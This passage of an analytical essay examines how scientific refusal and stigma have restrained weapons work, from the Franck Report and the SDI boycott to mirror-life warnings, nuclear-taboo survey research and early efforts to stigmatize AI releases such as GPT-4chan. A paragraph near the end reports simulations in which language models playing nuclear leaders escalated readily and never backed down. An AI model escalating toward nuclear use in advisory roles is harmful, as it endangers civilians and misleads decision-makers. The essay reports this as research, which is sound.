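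They also hoped that the public would treat the bomb like poison gas. The United States had large stocks of gas, but polls suggested that Americans would disapprove of using it even to shorten the war with Japan. Franck and his colleagues considered this revulsion partly irrational, since they thought gas no more inhuman than bombs and bullets. But they could use it to answer people who said taxpayers would expect some return on such an expensive weapon. The public had accepted that the army might own gas and never use it, so it might accept the same for the atomic bomb.

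The Franck Report forecast the arms race well. It said other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union, helped by its spies, tested a bomb in 1949. The report was less accurate about public opinion, since most Americans at first approved of the bombings and the comparison with poison gas took years of campaigning to catch on.

The report had almost no effect on the decision. According to the Nuclear Museum, by the time the report reached Washington, the committee advising on the bomb had already recommended using it as soon as possible and without warning. Five days after Franck's group finished, a panel of more prominent physicists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, gave the opposite advice. *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945) acknowledged a duty to use the weapons to help save American lives. With scientists on both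 sides, officials could take the advice they preferred. Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then circulated a petition, which 69 people signed in Chicago and 67 at the project's site in Oak Ridge. President Truman did not see the petition before Hiroshima.

Secrecy was the main obstacle, because the people with the strongest objections could address only officials. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the Franck report, remembered feeling "surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall". After the war, they could speak publicly. In September 1945, much the same group founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine about the dangers of nuclear weapons. Rotblat helped found the Pugwash conferences in 1957, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met to discuss disarmament, and he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organization. These warnings came too late to stop the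 first bombs, but they helped the campaign against fallout.

In April 1957, Chancellor Adenauer, who wanted nuclear arms for the new West German army, described tactical warheads as little more than improved artillery. Eighteen leading West German physicists publicly replied that month that a single tactical weapon could do as much damage as the Hiroshima bomb. They declared that none of them would help make, test or use nuclear weapons, though they would gladly continue to work on nuclear energy. One of the signers, Otto Hahn, had served in Haber's gas unit.

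Parliament voted the next year to give the army weapons that could carry nuclear warheads, with the warheads under American control. West Germany never built a bomb, but it had already promised in 1954 not to make one, so the physicists were refusing work that their government had not asked them to do. Their declaration worked better as a warning than as a refusal. It contradicted the chancellor on a question they obviously understood better than he did, and it helped start a large protest movement.

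### The missile-defense pledge

The largest attempt to bind colleagues with a pledge began in 1985, when the Pentagon was recruiting university researchers for SDI. Scientists at Cornell and the University of Illinois promised not to seek or accept the program's money and asked others to join them. By October the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses, and The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985) reported that most of the physics faculty had signed at 12 of them. By May 1986, according to Physics Today, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* reported that the signers included 57 percent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments.

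The pledge failed as a way of withholding skill. In the first months of 1986, the SDI office received 3,000 unsolicited proposals for basic research and had money for only 10 percent of them. It could have lost nine in ten applicants and still spent its budget, although it might have lost the best ones. James Ionson, the office's chief scientist, said that most signers worked in fields irrelevant to missile defense. He was defending his own program, but he had a point, because scientists who would never have applied for the money gave up nothing by refusing it.

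The signers also wanted to lower the program's standing. In the text reproduced by the American Physical Society, they argued that taking part would "give legitimacy to this program" just when the government was using famous universities to win support in Congress. According to *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'*, the physicist and Nobel laureate Philip Anderson told reporters that one important aim was to let the public know that scientists did not expect the system to work.

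They largely succeeded in making that known. A group of scientists supporting SDI attracted only about 90 signers, according to Physics Today's *APS groups discuss SDI impact on physics*. The Scientist's *U.K. Petition Rejects SDI* reported that more than 500 British scientists had also refused the money. It also described a Cornell survey of 663 members of the US National Academy of Sciences, in which 78 percent of respondents strongly doubted that the system could be both cost-effective and able to survive an attack.

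It is much less clear whether this changed the program. Kogut claimed in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* that the scientists' campaign had convinced many members of Congress, but he was one of its organizers. Congress regularly gave SDI less than Reagan requested, though budget deficits and the technical problems could explain that without any pledge. The program continued until 1993, after the Cold War ended, and never produced the shield Reagan had promised.

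Some scientists who disliked SDI also disliked the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina was deeply concerned about the program's goals but urged "extreme caution" about pressuring colleagues. It is hard for a boycott to avoid this objection, because a pledge that puts no pressure on anyone mostly records what people would have done anyway. A graduate student who wanted SDI money in a department where nearly everyone had signed would have felt that pressure, even though no rule stopped them from applying.

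### Chemists against a ban

American chemists had also organized as a profession to influence Congress, but they did it to defend chemical weapons. In the 1920s, the American Chemical Society campaigned against the Geneva Protocol, arguing that gas was more humane than older ways of killing soldiers. The army's gas service, chemical companies and veterans' groups made similar arguments. The Senate set the treaty aside in December 1926 without a vote, and the United States did not ratify it until 1975.

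The chemists may well have believed what they said, since most soldiers injured by gas survived. But the war had brought their profession money, prestige and a patriotic role, and a treaty condemning gas would have implied that many of the society's members had done something shameful. A professional body can therefore spread a stigma through a field or defend the field against it, and it is likely to defend the field when its members already depend on the work.

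### An organism that does not exist yet

Biologists have recently tried to set a limit much earlier. Many molecules in living things are chiral, meaning they can exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium's chiral molecules would all have the opposite handedness. Nobody can make one yet, but chemists already make individual mirror-image molecules, which are promising as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

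In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against ever making such a bacterium. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* that immune systems recognize invaders largely by the shape of their molecules and might not notice a reversed one. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might not be able to eat it. It could therefore cause fatal infections in many species of plants and animals, including humans, and spread through the environment like an invasive species. The group thought making one was at least a decade away and would require large investments.

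They did not trust built-in safeguards to prevent this. Biologists could design a mirror bacterium that depends on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but once it existed, someone else could remove the restriction fairly easily. The same objection applies to the refusals built into open-weight AI models.

Some of the people issuing the warning had wanted to make mirror cells themselves. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, Ornes (2026) describes a 2019 workshop where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists looked for daring projects that the US National Science Foundation could fund. John Glass, a biologist who attended, said that everybody thought mirror bacteria were "cool" and that no immunologist was there to disagree. Kate Adamala, another biologist, shared a grant to explore the idea.

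Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy, a nonprofit that was studying catastrophic biological risks, paid the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt to look into biosecurity problems, including mirror life. In February 2022 he described his worries to David Relman, a specialist in infectious disease at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman took the question to ecologists and immunologists, who could not reassure him either. The group grew to include Adamala and later Glass, and it asked experts to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence. The scientists who could have built mirror cells needed outsiders to show them why they shouldn't. Their warning is more credible because they were giving up a project of their own.

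Funders responded fairly quickly. In *Danger in the mirror*, Ireland (2026) recalls that the National Science Foundation had awarded $4 million for mirror-cell research in 2019 and Chinese and European funders had supported related work. Researchers have since scaled back or abandoned these projects. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other American funders have announced they will not fund research aimed at creating mirror organisms. Britain's main public research funder, UKRI, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

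The American government went further in July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms, which it mentions in a footnote. Institutions that fail to recognize and report prohibited research can lose federal money for up to five years. The policy does not ban privately funded work, though an official working group is supposed to consider how to control it. Institutions that receive federal money must also report dangerous research they conduct with other funds.

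Scientific academies and international bodies have mostly issued warnings and held meetings. The US National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a workshop on the subject, and the Institut Pasteur in Paris also held discussions. At a biotechnology conference in February 2025, participants signed a statement opposing the creation of mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not already imposed a moratorium. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* pointed out in October 2026 that there was still no binding global ban.

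The J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* recommends preventing the creation of these organisms while continuing research on mirror molecules. The institute's support is not surprising, since Glass works there. The scientists who issued the warning believe nobody is now trying to make a mirror bacterium. They are well placed to know about published research, but they could easily miss a secret project.

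Other scientists consider the alarm exaggerated. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, says in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" in nature. Critics also point out that some sugars on the surface of cells already come in both mirror-image forms and that immune systems recognize both. Researchers could test some of these points with mirror molecules, without making a living organism, and Fady's center has drawn up a list of experiments. But nobody could confirm the worst predictions without creating the organism itself.

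Scientists find it harder to agree on how far short of a mirror bacterium research should stop. A ribosome is the part of a cell that makes proteins. A mirror version could produce mirror-image drugs efficiently, but it would also be an important step toward a mirror cell. Adamala would draw the line there, according to Ornes. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, thinks mirror ribosomes are worth developing and considers mirror organisms far beyond present science. He may be right about the medical benefits. But scientists are much more willing to give up mirror bacteria, which nobody can make and hardly anyone needs, than mirror ribosomes, which some of them could build a career on.

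### When refusal matters

Refusal withholds skill most effectively when few others could do the work. Meitner had hundreds of potential substitutes, and the SDI signers had thousands. Today only a small number of laboratories have much prospect of making a mirror bacterium, so refusal by a few dozen scientists and their funders can make a real difference. This advantage may not last. The UN secretary-general's scientific advisers warned in March 2026 that further progress could increase "the range of actors" able to attempt it, according to BBC Science Focus. Refusal can give governments time to make rules, but it is a poor replacement for them. Some of the scientists behind the original warning wrote in Think Global Health's *Mirror Life* that self-restraint is not enough and that governments need to turn it into lasting policy.

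Belonging to a shared profession also helps scientists refuse, if it has journals and meetings, and peers and funders whose good opinion they need. The biologists could publish in *Science* and raise their concerns directly with the agencies that had been funding them. Rotblat could not even explain himself to his colleagues. Scientists in the Soviet biological program also had professional ties, but the state controlled those ties and kept the work secret. As the American chemists showed, a strong professional body is useful only if its members can still condemn the work without losing too much themselves.

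The timing of an objection matters a great deal. Franck's committee objected when the government had already spent a fortune on the bomb and was weeks away from testing it. The biologists who opposed mirror bacteria objected before anyone could make one, and the few people who had grants for such work could move to closely related research. Their decision was also easier because they saw little benefit in the organism that they could not get in other ways. So far, nobody has had to keep the promise not to make one under pressure from a war, a rival or a large amount of money.

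Scientists who build AI models already have their careers and a great deal of money invested in the work, so a general refusal to build capable models would come very late. They could more plausibly refuse to help release a specific dangerous capability that no developer has yet published, provided they agree to refuse before any company's business depends on giving that capability away.

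## Does stigma restrain anyone? The evidence

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. A taboo would explain this record, but so would fear of retaliation, doubts about the weapons' military usefulness, or luck. Because the record fits all of these explanations, it does not prove that stigma restrains anyone. Britain and Germany likewise had several reasons for not using gas against each other in the Second World War.

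Luck could explain more of the record of nuclear non-use than people tend to assume. If every year since 1945 had carried an independent 1 percent chance of a nuclear attack, the probability of getting through 81 years without one would be 0.99 to the power of 81, or about 44 percent. At 2 percent a year, it would be about 19 percent. These risks are invented, since nobody knows the real one, but a fairly dangerous world could easily have produced the same history.

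### Where the explanations disagree

Cases where the explanations predict different behavior are more informative. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) criticizes researchers for usually testing self-interest against morality as if each were a single explanation. Moral restraint, for example, may come from horror at nuclear weapons or from noncombatant immunity, the rule that armies must not deliberately attack civilians. Someone who cares only about noncombatant immunity would not object to a nuclear attack on a warship in mid-ocean.

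| Explanation | Restraint should hold | Restraint should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo on the weapon | Even if the weapon works best, the enemy can't retaliate and no civilian dies | Almost never |
| Noncombatant immunity | When an attack would kill many civilians, whatever the weapon | When a small warhead could hit a remote military target |
| Fear of retaliation | Against nuclear-armed states and countries they protect | Against isolated enemies without nuclear weapons |
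| Low military usefulness | When ordinary weapons work as well | When only a nuclear weapon can destroy the target |
| Tradition of nonuse | When breaking the precedent would cost more than the attack would gain | When the stakes are high enough |
| Luck | In no particular pattern | In no particular pattern |

The political scientist T. V. Paul argued in a 2009 book that there is a tradition of nonuse, a weaker claim than that there is a taboo, and Scott Sagan holds a similar view. In Goddard and Larkin's summary, leaders habitually treat nuclear weapons differently and expect serious consequences if anyone breaks the habit. A leader who respects this tradition may still consider a nuclear strike, then reject it because of the precedent it would set or the damage to the country's reputation. Under a taboo in the strict sense, the leader would not make that calculation.

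Paul's claim is more believable than the claim of a strict taboo but harder to disprove, because any restraint can be credited to the tradition and any attack can be explained by high stakes. The claim becomes testable only when someone says in advance how high the stakes would have to be to override the tradition.

Few historical cases cleanly test whether stigma restrains states. Tannenwald points to Vietnam, where the United States did not use nuclear weapons against an enemy that had none. North Vietnam could not have retaliated in kind, which counts against the simplest version of deterrence, but its patrons, the Soviet Union and China, had nuclear weapons. American leaders could also have worried that a nuclear strike would make such attacks more likely in later wars. The taboo remains untested in the hardest case, since no nuclear-armed state has had to choose between using the bomb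 and being destroyed by an invader.

### What people say they would do

Researchers have tried to design better tests using survey experiments. They describe an imaginary crisis and randomly vary one or two details between groups of respondents. If the groups answer differently, the changed details are probably the reason.

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans about a nuclear attack on al-Qaeda. Respondents became much more willing to use nuclear weapons when these were better than conventional ones at destroying an important target. Those who opposed a nuclear attack mostly feared that it would set a precedent for other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. *Atomic Aversion* concludes that the public had only a weak aversion to nuclear use.

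In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) then tested a scenario modeled on President Truman's choice in 1945. Iran has started a war that has already killed more than 10,000 American troops (War on the Rocks, *When the world's at stake*). The United States can continue its ground invasion, which would kill about 20,000 more, or bomb the city of Mashhad. The scenario makes clear that the bombing is meant to kill civilians and shock Iran's government into surrender (The National Interest, *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*).

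The survey polled a representative sample of Americans in 2015. *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, a later debate about the study, reports that 56 percent preferred a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 civilians to the invasion. CISAC's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, a notice of a talk by Sagan, reports that 60 percent said they would approve of the attack, and the share was the same for an attack that would kill 2 million. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that the public's support for noncombatant immunity was "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war".

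This result weakens one piece of evidence for the taboo, the long decline in American approval of the 1945 bombings. Americans polled about Hiroshima decades later were judging an old war against a country that had since become an ally. When Sagan and Valentino gave respondents a hypothetical war with a new enemy and new American casualties, most chose to use nuclear weapons, as Truman had.

Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino extended the research from the United States to Britain, France and Israel in *Kettles of Hawks* (2022). As Goddard and Larkin report, people in all four countries preferred conventional weapons, all else being equal, but would support using nuclear weapons that worked better. Their support fell as the expected number of civilian deaths rose. This pattern fits a mix of military calculation and concern for civilians better than it fits a taboo on the weapon.

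Schwartz (2024) ran three experiments in the United States and one in India to test whether people condemn nuclear attacks more when another country carries them out. Respondents were about as likely to approve of a nuclear attack by an ally or partner as of one by their own government. They approved less of nuclear attacks by countries that were neither allies nor partners, but they also approved less of those countries' conventional attacks. They seem to have cared more about the attacker than the weapon. In Lawfare, Schwartz puts support for nuclear use at 37 to 54 percent and acknowledges that none of the hypothetical targets had nuclear weapons.

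### The price of restraint

Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, measured how support for using nuclear weapons changes as restraint would mean more American deaths. In autumn 2024, they surveyed 2,957 American adults about another imaginary war with Iran that the United States was expected to win in any case. Some respondents read that continuing the ground war would kill 100 American troops, while others read figures of up to 40,000. One group read only about political tension and public opposition to the war.

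When the story did not mention troop losses, 13.8 percent of respondents preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, compared with 50 percent when 40,000 American lives were at stake. Support for a strike that would kill 2 million rose from 14.8 to 35.9 percent. More than a fifth of respondents preferred a nuclear strike when it would save just 100 soldiers.

Many respondents seem to have compared the two death tolls. "I think that 100,000 foreigners for 40,000 Americans is ok," one wrote, after rejecting the larger strike. But when American losses were low, their answers differed little whether the bomb would kill 100,000 people or 2 million. Slovic and colleagues attribute this partly to psychic numbing, the tendency to feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows.

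Respondents' general attitudes to punishment also mattered. The survey included eight questions about subjects such as the death penalty, the existence of Hell and whether some people deserve to suffer. People who gave the harsher answer to at least five questions were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as those who gave it to one or none. More than 40 percent of the harshest group would have launched either strike to save 100 soldiers. Fewer than 20 percent would have done so when the story did not mention troop losses, which suggests they were not simply looking for an excuse to punish Iran.

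Support never rose above 50 percent in this survey, whereas 56 percent chose the strike in 2015 with only 20,000 American lives at stake. The samples are too different to show that the aversion has grown. Slovic and colleagues used paid volunteers from an online platform and recruited about as many Republicans as Democrats.

These experiments are strong evidence against a taboo that nearly everyone shares, but weaker evidence against one that only some people hold. In the survey by Slovic and colleagues, half the respondents refused to kill 100,000 civilians even to save 40,000 of their own troops. Some may have been weighing the risks, but others may have felt that saving any number of troops could not justify a nuclear attack. A government would have to take such people seriously even if they were a minority.

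The respondents who chose a nuclear strike may have had moral reasons. Schwartz argues that people often regard violence as virtuous when it protects their own group, and many Americans think their government has a duty to bring its soldiers home alive. In the survey by Slovic and colleagues, women supported the strikes more often than men whenever the story gave a number of expected troop deaths, and less often when it did not. Someone can believe that nuclear weapons are terrible and still put that duty first, in which case the norm against nuclear use exists but another norm outweighs it.

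### The weapon or the victims

Sagan and Valentino's Iran survey also included a version in which conventional bombs would be used to deliberately kill 100,000 civilians in a city. In that version, 67 percent preferred the bombing to the invasion, 11 percentage points more than when the bomb was nuclear. Because the death toll was the same, the gap roughly measures how much respondents objected to the nuclear weapon itself.

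Other people object to the weapon even when it would kill nobody. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco asked Russians about a war with NATO in the Baltics. Goddard and Larkin report that the respondents would not support even a demonstration explosion in an unpopulated area, so concern for civilians can't have been their only reason. Fear of NATO's response might have been another. Schwartz also makes this point about a study by Lauren Sukin, in which most Americans and South Koreans opposed using nuclear weapons first against Russia or North Korea. Both studies asked about enemies that could retaliate, which makes restraint an easy choice.

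More accurate weapons are making the difference between the two objections matter in practice. Goddard and Larkin cite an estimate that an American attack on China's missile silos with the current Minuteman III missile would kill 3 to 4 million people, whereas smaller, more precise nuclear weapons might kill as few as 700. The estimate assumes that the warheads explode in the air, which limits fallout, and they warn that the real effects would be hard to predict. Such weapons remove much of the objection for people who mainly oppose killing civilians, but they should make no difference to people who object to nuclear weapons as such.

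Smaller nuclear weapons could either weaken or strengthen the fear of retaliation. A leader might be less afraid to use one because it might provoke a smaller response. But a threat to retaliate with one would be easier to believe, because carrying it out would no longer mean destroying both countries, and this might deter the first strike. James Cartwright, a retired general who had commanded the American nuclear forces, said in 2017 that precision could make the weapons more usable.

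Campaigners can weaken their own case if they talk mainly about the victims. In the 1980s, Catholic bishops condemned nuclear deterrence because it relied on instruments of mass slaughter. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter replied that this was a moral reason to build more precise weapons, which would kill fewer people by accident. Goddard and Larkin think advocates of precision could now say the same to ICAN, which calls nuclear weapons indiscriminate and inhumane, although opponents of the neutron bomb defeated a similar argument in the 1970s. A stigma on AI release would face this problem too, because a developer could always claim, sometimes correctly, that a new safeguard had removed the danger.

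People may also accept a smaller attack because a larger one makes it look moderate. Slovic and colleagues first asked some respondents only about the strike that would kill 2 million people. When they later added the option of killing 100,000, overall support for nuclear use rose. Among respondents who had considered the smaller strike first, adding the larger one hardly changed overall support, which went from 31.6 to 32.2 percent.

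### Arguments that survive a reply

Survey answers also depend on what people have just read. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the Iran experiment with added material on ethics and the laws of war and, according to Goddard and Larkin, found that norms against attacking civilians significantly reduced support. Schwartz describes other studies in which opposition from political leaders or vivid accounts of civilian suffering had a similar effect. None of these studies found anything close to an absolute refusal.

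In a real crisis, people would hear arguments for a nuclear attack as well as against it, so Sagan and Valentino gave people arguments from both sides in *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments* (2025). CISAC, Sagan's research center at Stanford, reports in *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* that counterarguments largely canceled the effects of most messages. The main exception was a warning that an American nuclear attack would encourage other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. Legal and moral arguments had much smaller effects.

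This fits Paul's tradition better than Tannenwald's taboo, because worrying about a precedent is a form of prudence. It also matches what opponents of nuclear use told Press and colleagues in the earlier survey. But the worry makes sense only because people already see nuclear weapons as a separate category that nobody has used since 1945; nobody argues that one more conventional air raid would set a terrible precedent. Campaigners and governments had to establish that category before self-interest could help preserve it, and it can now restrain people who feel no special horror at the bomb.

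### Leaders and their advisers

None of the people answering these surveys could order a nuclear attack. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) criticize the experiments for using fictitious scenarios without real political stakes or context. Respondents in the Iran surveys could choose only an invasion or a bombing, not negotiations or a ceasefire. In a real war, they would also have heard from generals, foreign governments and the president's opponents. Goddard and Larkin add that officials who have studied nuclear strategy and the laws of war may think differently from the general public.

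Public opinion can restrain leaders even if they misjudge it. Eisenhower and Dulles worried in secret about how the rest of the world would react to a nuclear strike. If Schwartz's results apply to allied countries in general, leaders may be overestimating how angry their allies would be, but that belief would still restrain them for as long as they held it. Goddard and Larkin suggest that researchers might do better to stop surveying the public on these questions, partly because the surveys might make attacks on civilians seem acceptable.

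War games bring researchers somewhat closer to the people who would make the decision. In these games, officials and other specialists play governments in an imaginary crisis and have to explain their moves to one another. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied games held between 1958 and 1972. Goddard and Larkin report that the players worried about retaliation, but also about being seen as warmongers and the effects of fighting an immoral war.

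The players knew that no real city would be destroyed, so they may have been more reckless than they would have been in office. They may also have been trying to look responsible in front of colleagues. That would still be evidence of a norm, because condemning nuclear use only earns respect from people who think it deserves condemnation. We cannot tell from the games how much the norm mattered, since fear of retaliation alone might have restrained a player who also feared disgrace.

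At least one archival statement separates concern about world opinion from military considerations more clearly. During the Korean War, an American official observed that an atomic attack might achieve exactly the same military results as a conventional one, yet "the effect on world opinion will be vastly different". Much like Sagan and Valentino in their survey, he held the military outcome constant, changed only the weapon, and concluded that the weapon made a difference.

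Other statements that sound like a taboo are about consequences. William Perry, a former US defense secretary, told the Senate in 2017 that he could not imagine a situation in which he would have recommended a nuclear first strike, because it would probably end civilization. That is a good reason to avoid a large nuclear war, but it applies much less to using a single small warhead against a country that cannot retaliate.

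Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The taboo did not prevent nuclear escalation. The models treated nuclear weapons as a means to an end, though they rarely launched all-out attacks, and none chose to back down completely. These results are a reason to be careful about using such models as military advisers, but they are not evidence about human leaders. Unlike human leaders, the models did not risk losing a city or have to answer to voters, and they were playing a game that one side had to win. Payne says that researchers must check such simulations against known patterns of human reasoning. In an earlier comparison he cites, language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts given the same crisis.

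### How much stigma does

There is fairly strong evidence that stigma makes a weapon politically harder to use. Officials who wanted to use nuclear weapons complained about this in private, and survey respondents were less willing to kill the same number of people with a nuclear bomb than with ordinary ones. But the effect is limited. An 11-point gap would not stop a popular president, and half the respondents to the latest survey would have used a nuclear weapon to save enough soldiers.

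There is less evidence that stigma removes options from discussion. American officials debated nuclear strikes during the wars in Korea and Vietnam, and historical work cited by Goddard and Larkin finds that the subject had not completely disappeared by the 1991 Gulf War. Archives may understate the effect, however, because proposals nobody thinks of leave no record. Stigma probably influences what armies prepare more than what leaders say in a crisis, as the history of gas weapons before 1939 suggests.

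Stigma alone has a poor record of stopping people determined to have or use a weapon. Assad used sarin, and the Soviet Union built its biological weapons in secret. Nobody knows whether the nuclear taboo would do better, since no nuclear-armed government has been desperate enough to test it. Stigma is most likely to change a decision when the decision-maker has a tolerable alternative and needs the good opinion of others. Most AI companies deciding whether to publish a model are in that position, but a government about to lose a war may not be.

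## Attempts to stigmatize AI releases so far

In July 2015, at the opening of an international conference on artificial intelligence, researchers announced the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015). It asked for a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, such as an armed drone that searches for people who fit a description and kills them. The letter says that most chemists and biologists have "no interest in building chemical or biological weapons", and that most AI researchers feel the same way about AI weapons.

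The signers' main argument resembled Meselson's case against germ weapons. Autonomous weapons need no rare materials, so once a major power developed them they would become cheap and reach terrorists and dictators through the black market. The signers also did not want other people to "tarnish their field" and provoke a public backlash that would deprive society of AI's benefits.

The comparison overstates chemists' and biologists' opposition to weapons. American chemists campaigned against the Geneva Protocol in the 1920s, and the Soviet Union had no trouble staffing its secret biological program. Most chemists and biologists may still want nothing to do with weapons, but a government needs only a minority of them to run a weapons program.

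Signing the letter also took little commitment. Scientists who joined the boycott of missile defense in the 1980s promised to turn down money, whereas the 2015 signers asked governments to act and promised nothing about their own work. Most were not AI researchers, since only 2,981 of the 20,171 signers worked in AI or robotics by an early count from the Future of Life Institute (2015). Max Tegmark, one of the institute's founders, nevertheless presented the letter as a kind of refusal. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a ban, quotes him saying that the experts building the technology "don't want anything to do with this".

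Some AI and robotics companies later went slightly further in *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*. They told the governments discussing autonomous weapons that they felt "especially responsible" because others might repurpose their technology to build such weapons. A norm against reckless release would need developers to accept this kind of responsibility. But both letters were about weapons, and neither objected to publishing general-purpose software that someone might put into one.

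### GPT-4chan

In 2022, researchers tried for the first time to disgrace someone over a particular language model. On June 3, Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, published a video about what he called "the most horrible model on the internet". He had further trained GPT-J, an open language model, on more than three million threads from the politics section of 4chan, an anonymous message board. Many users of that section write racist, antisemitic and misogynist messages, and the model learned to write like them. Kilcher then had bots post more than 30,000 of the model's messages on the board in a few days, without revealing that they were bots.

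According to The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI, he released the trained model along with the video. Anyone could download it from Hugging Face, get the code for running it on a server, or chat with it on a website. He did not release the code for the bots. In the model's documentation, he warned that it would very likely produce hate speech and strongly recommended against using it in the real world without strict limits.

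Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, pointed out the model on Hugging Face the same day. She later wrote that the experiment would never have passed a research ethics board. Hugging Face's engineers hurriedly built a way to restrict who could download the model, and the company soon disabled access completely. Fortune (2022) reported that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that letting the model post on 4chan was "pretty bad and inappropriate". But Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before the release, and one of its employees admitted that the company probably should have asked him to wait. People had already downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several offered copies elsewhere.

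Kilcher's main defense was that nobody could name "an actual, concrete instance" of harm the model had caused, or even a likely harm that older models could not also cause. He told The Verge that the project was a prank and that users of that board expected bots and foul language anyway. He also said the model was useful for research and did better than GPT-3, a leading model of the time, on a test of truthfulness.

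Andrey Kurenkov, who wrote The Gradient's article, gave little weight to the test result because both models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version. He agreed that researchers could use the model to study hate speech, but thought Kilcher could have sent it to those who asked, as he offered to do with the bots' logs. Kurenkov compared asking for proof of harm within days to publishing a toolkit for spreading malware and calling it harmless because nobody had reported damage yet.

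Kilcher was probably right that his bots made little difference to a board already full of hatred. But his standard would rule out any norm about risk, because critics who have to wait for a victim can only condemn releases that have already gone wrong.

On June 21, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated a formal condemnation of Kilcher's actions. By July 5 it had 360 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio and senior people at Meta and OpenAI. Liang and Reich wrote that AI researchers "currently lack community norms" for developing and deploying such models responsibly, and so it was essential that they "condemn clearly irresponsible practices". They had no rule to accuse Kilcher of breaking, so they used a flagrant case to help create one, much as norm entrepreneurs do in Finnemore and Sikkink's account.

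The signatories also had an easy target. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* complained of "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour" against a single independent researcher. No company's business depended on the model, and nobody gave up anything by signing. The statement was mostly about the bots. It accepted that someone might have good reason to train a model on toxic speech, for example to detect it, but condemned Kilcher's decision to deploy one deceptively. A reader could agree with all of this and still see nothing wrong with publishing the weights.

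The stigma hardly spread beyond the research community. The video became one of Kilcher's most watched, and his audience mostly liked it. Commenters on two large technology forums were also generally positive. Censure from colleagues has little effect on a person whose audience enjoys seeing those colleagues annoyed. Oakden-Rayner received transphobic and other hateful messages, which Kilcher condemned.

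Hugging Face could do more than the signers because it controlled the main place to get the model. But it acted after the weights were out, when shaming the developer could no longer remove the copies people had. A stigma on releasing weights therefore has to influence developers before they release them.

### Geoffrey Miller's moral backlash

In 2023 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller described a much broader stigma in an essay for a contest on the chance that someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043. AGI is roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Miller argued that most forecasters assumed money and talent would keep flowing into the field, and that they had overlooked the possibility that the public would come to see AI research as evil.

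Miller claims that people treat harmful things as evil to limit their spread. This habit is partly instinct and partly tradition, and it lets a group restrain its members without a government. He argues that generations of people have already learned to fear AI from *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*, so events only have to connect that fear to real systems. He expected these events to include fake pornography of real people and other sexual uses, killings with hacked cars or drones, and mass unemployment among educated professionals, who would have the time and skill to organize.

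Miller's next premise was that moral disgust is contagious. If people came to see AI as evil, they would shun whoever worked on it, invested in it or supplied it. Researchers would lose friends, investors would sell their shares, and banks and law firms would turn AI companies away. He thought AI researchers would be especially easy to shame because they were used to admiration and could find well-paid work elsewhere in computing. He expected this disgust to make laws easier to pass, and treaties too if it were global. People would report secret projects run by their neighbors and colleagues. He concluded that public disgust could slow AGI more than even very strict regulation.

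The essay took no position on whether such a backlash would be good, but Miller later campaigned for one. He urged people who fear AI to call the industry's leaders, employees and defenders evil, and to welcome back those who quit and spoke out against their former employers.

One critic replied that AI is far too broad a category to stigmatize. If a developer used it to make offensive pornography or killer robots, the public would blame that developer, and many respectable AI companies would join in. The critic also thought many uses of AI would bring benefits clearly larger than the harms Miller had in mind. Miller had pointed to fields such as behavior genetics, whose researchers have faced moral condemnation for decades. The critic answered that this was a small field with little funding, and that even there the stigma was much weaker than the one Miller imagined for AI.

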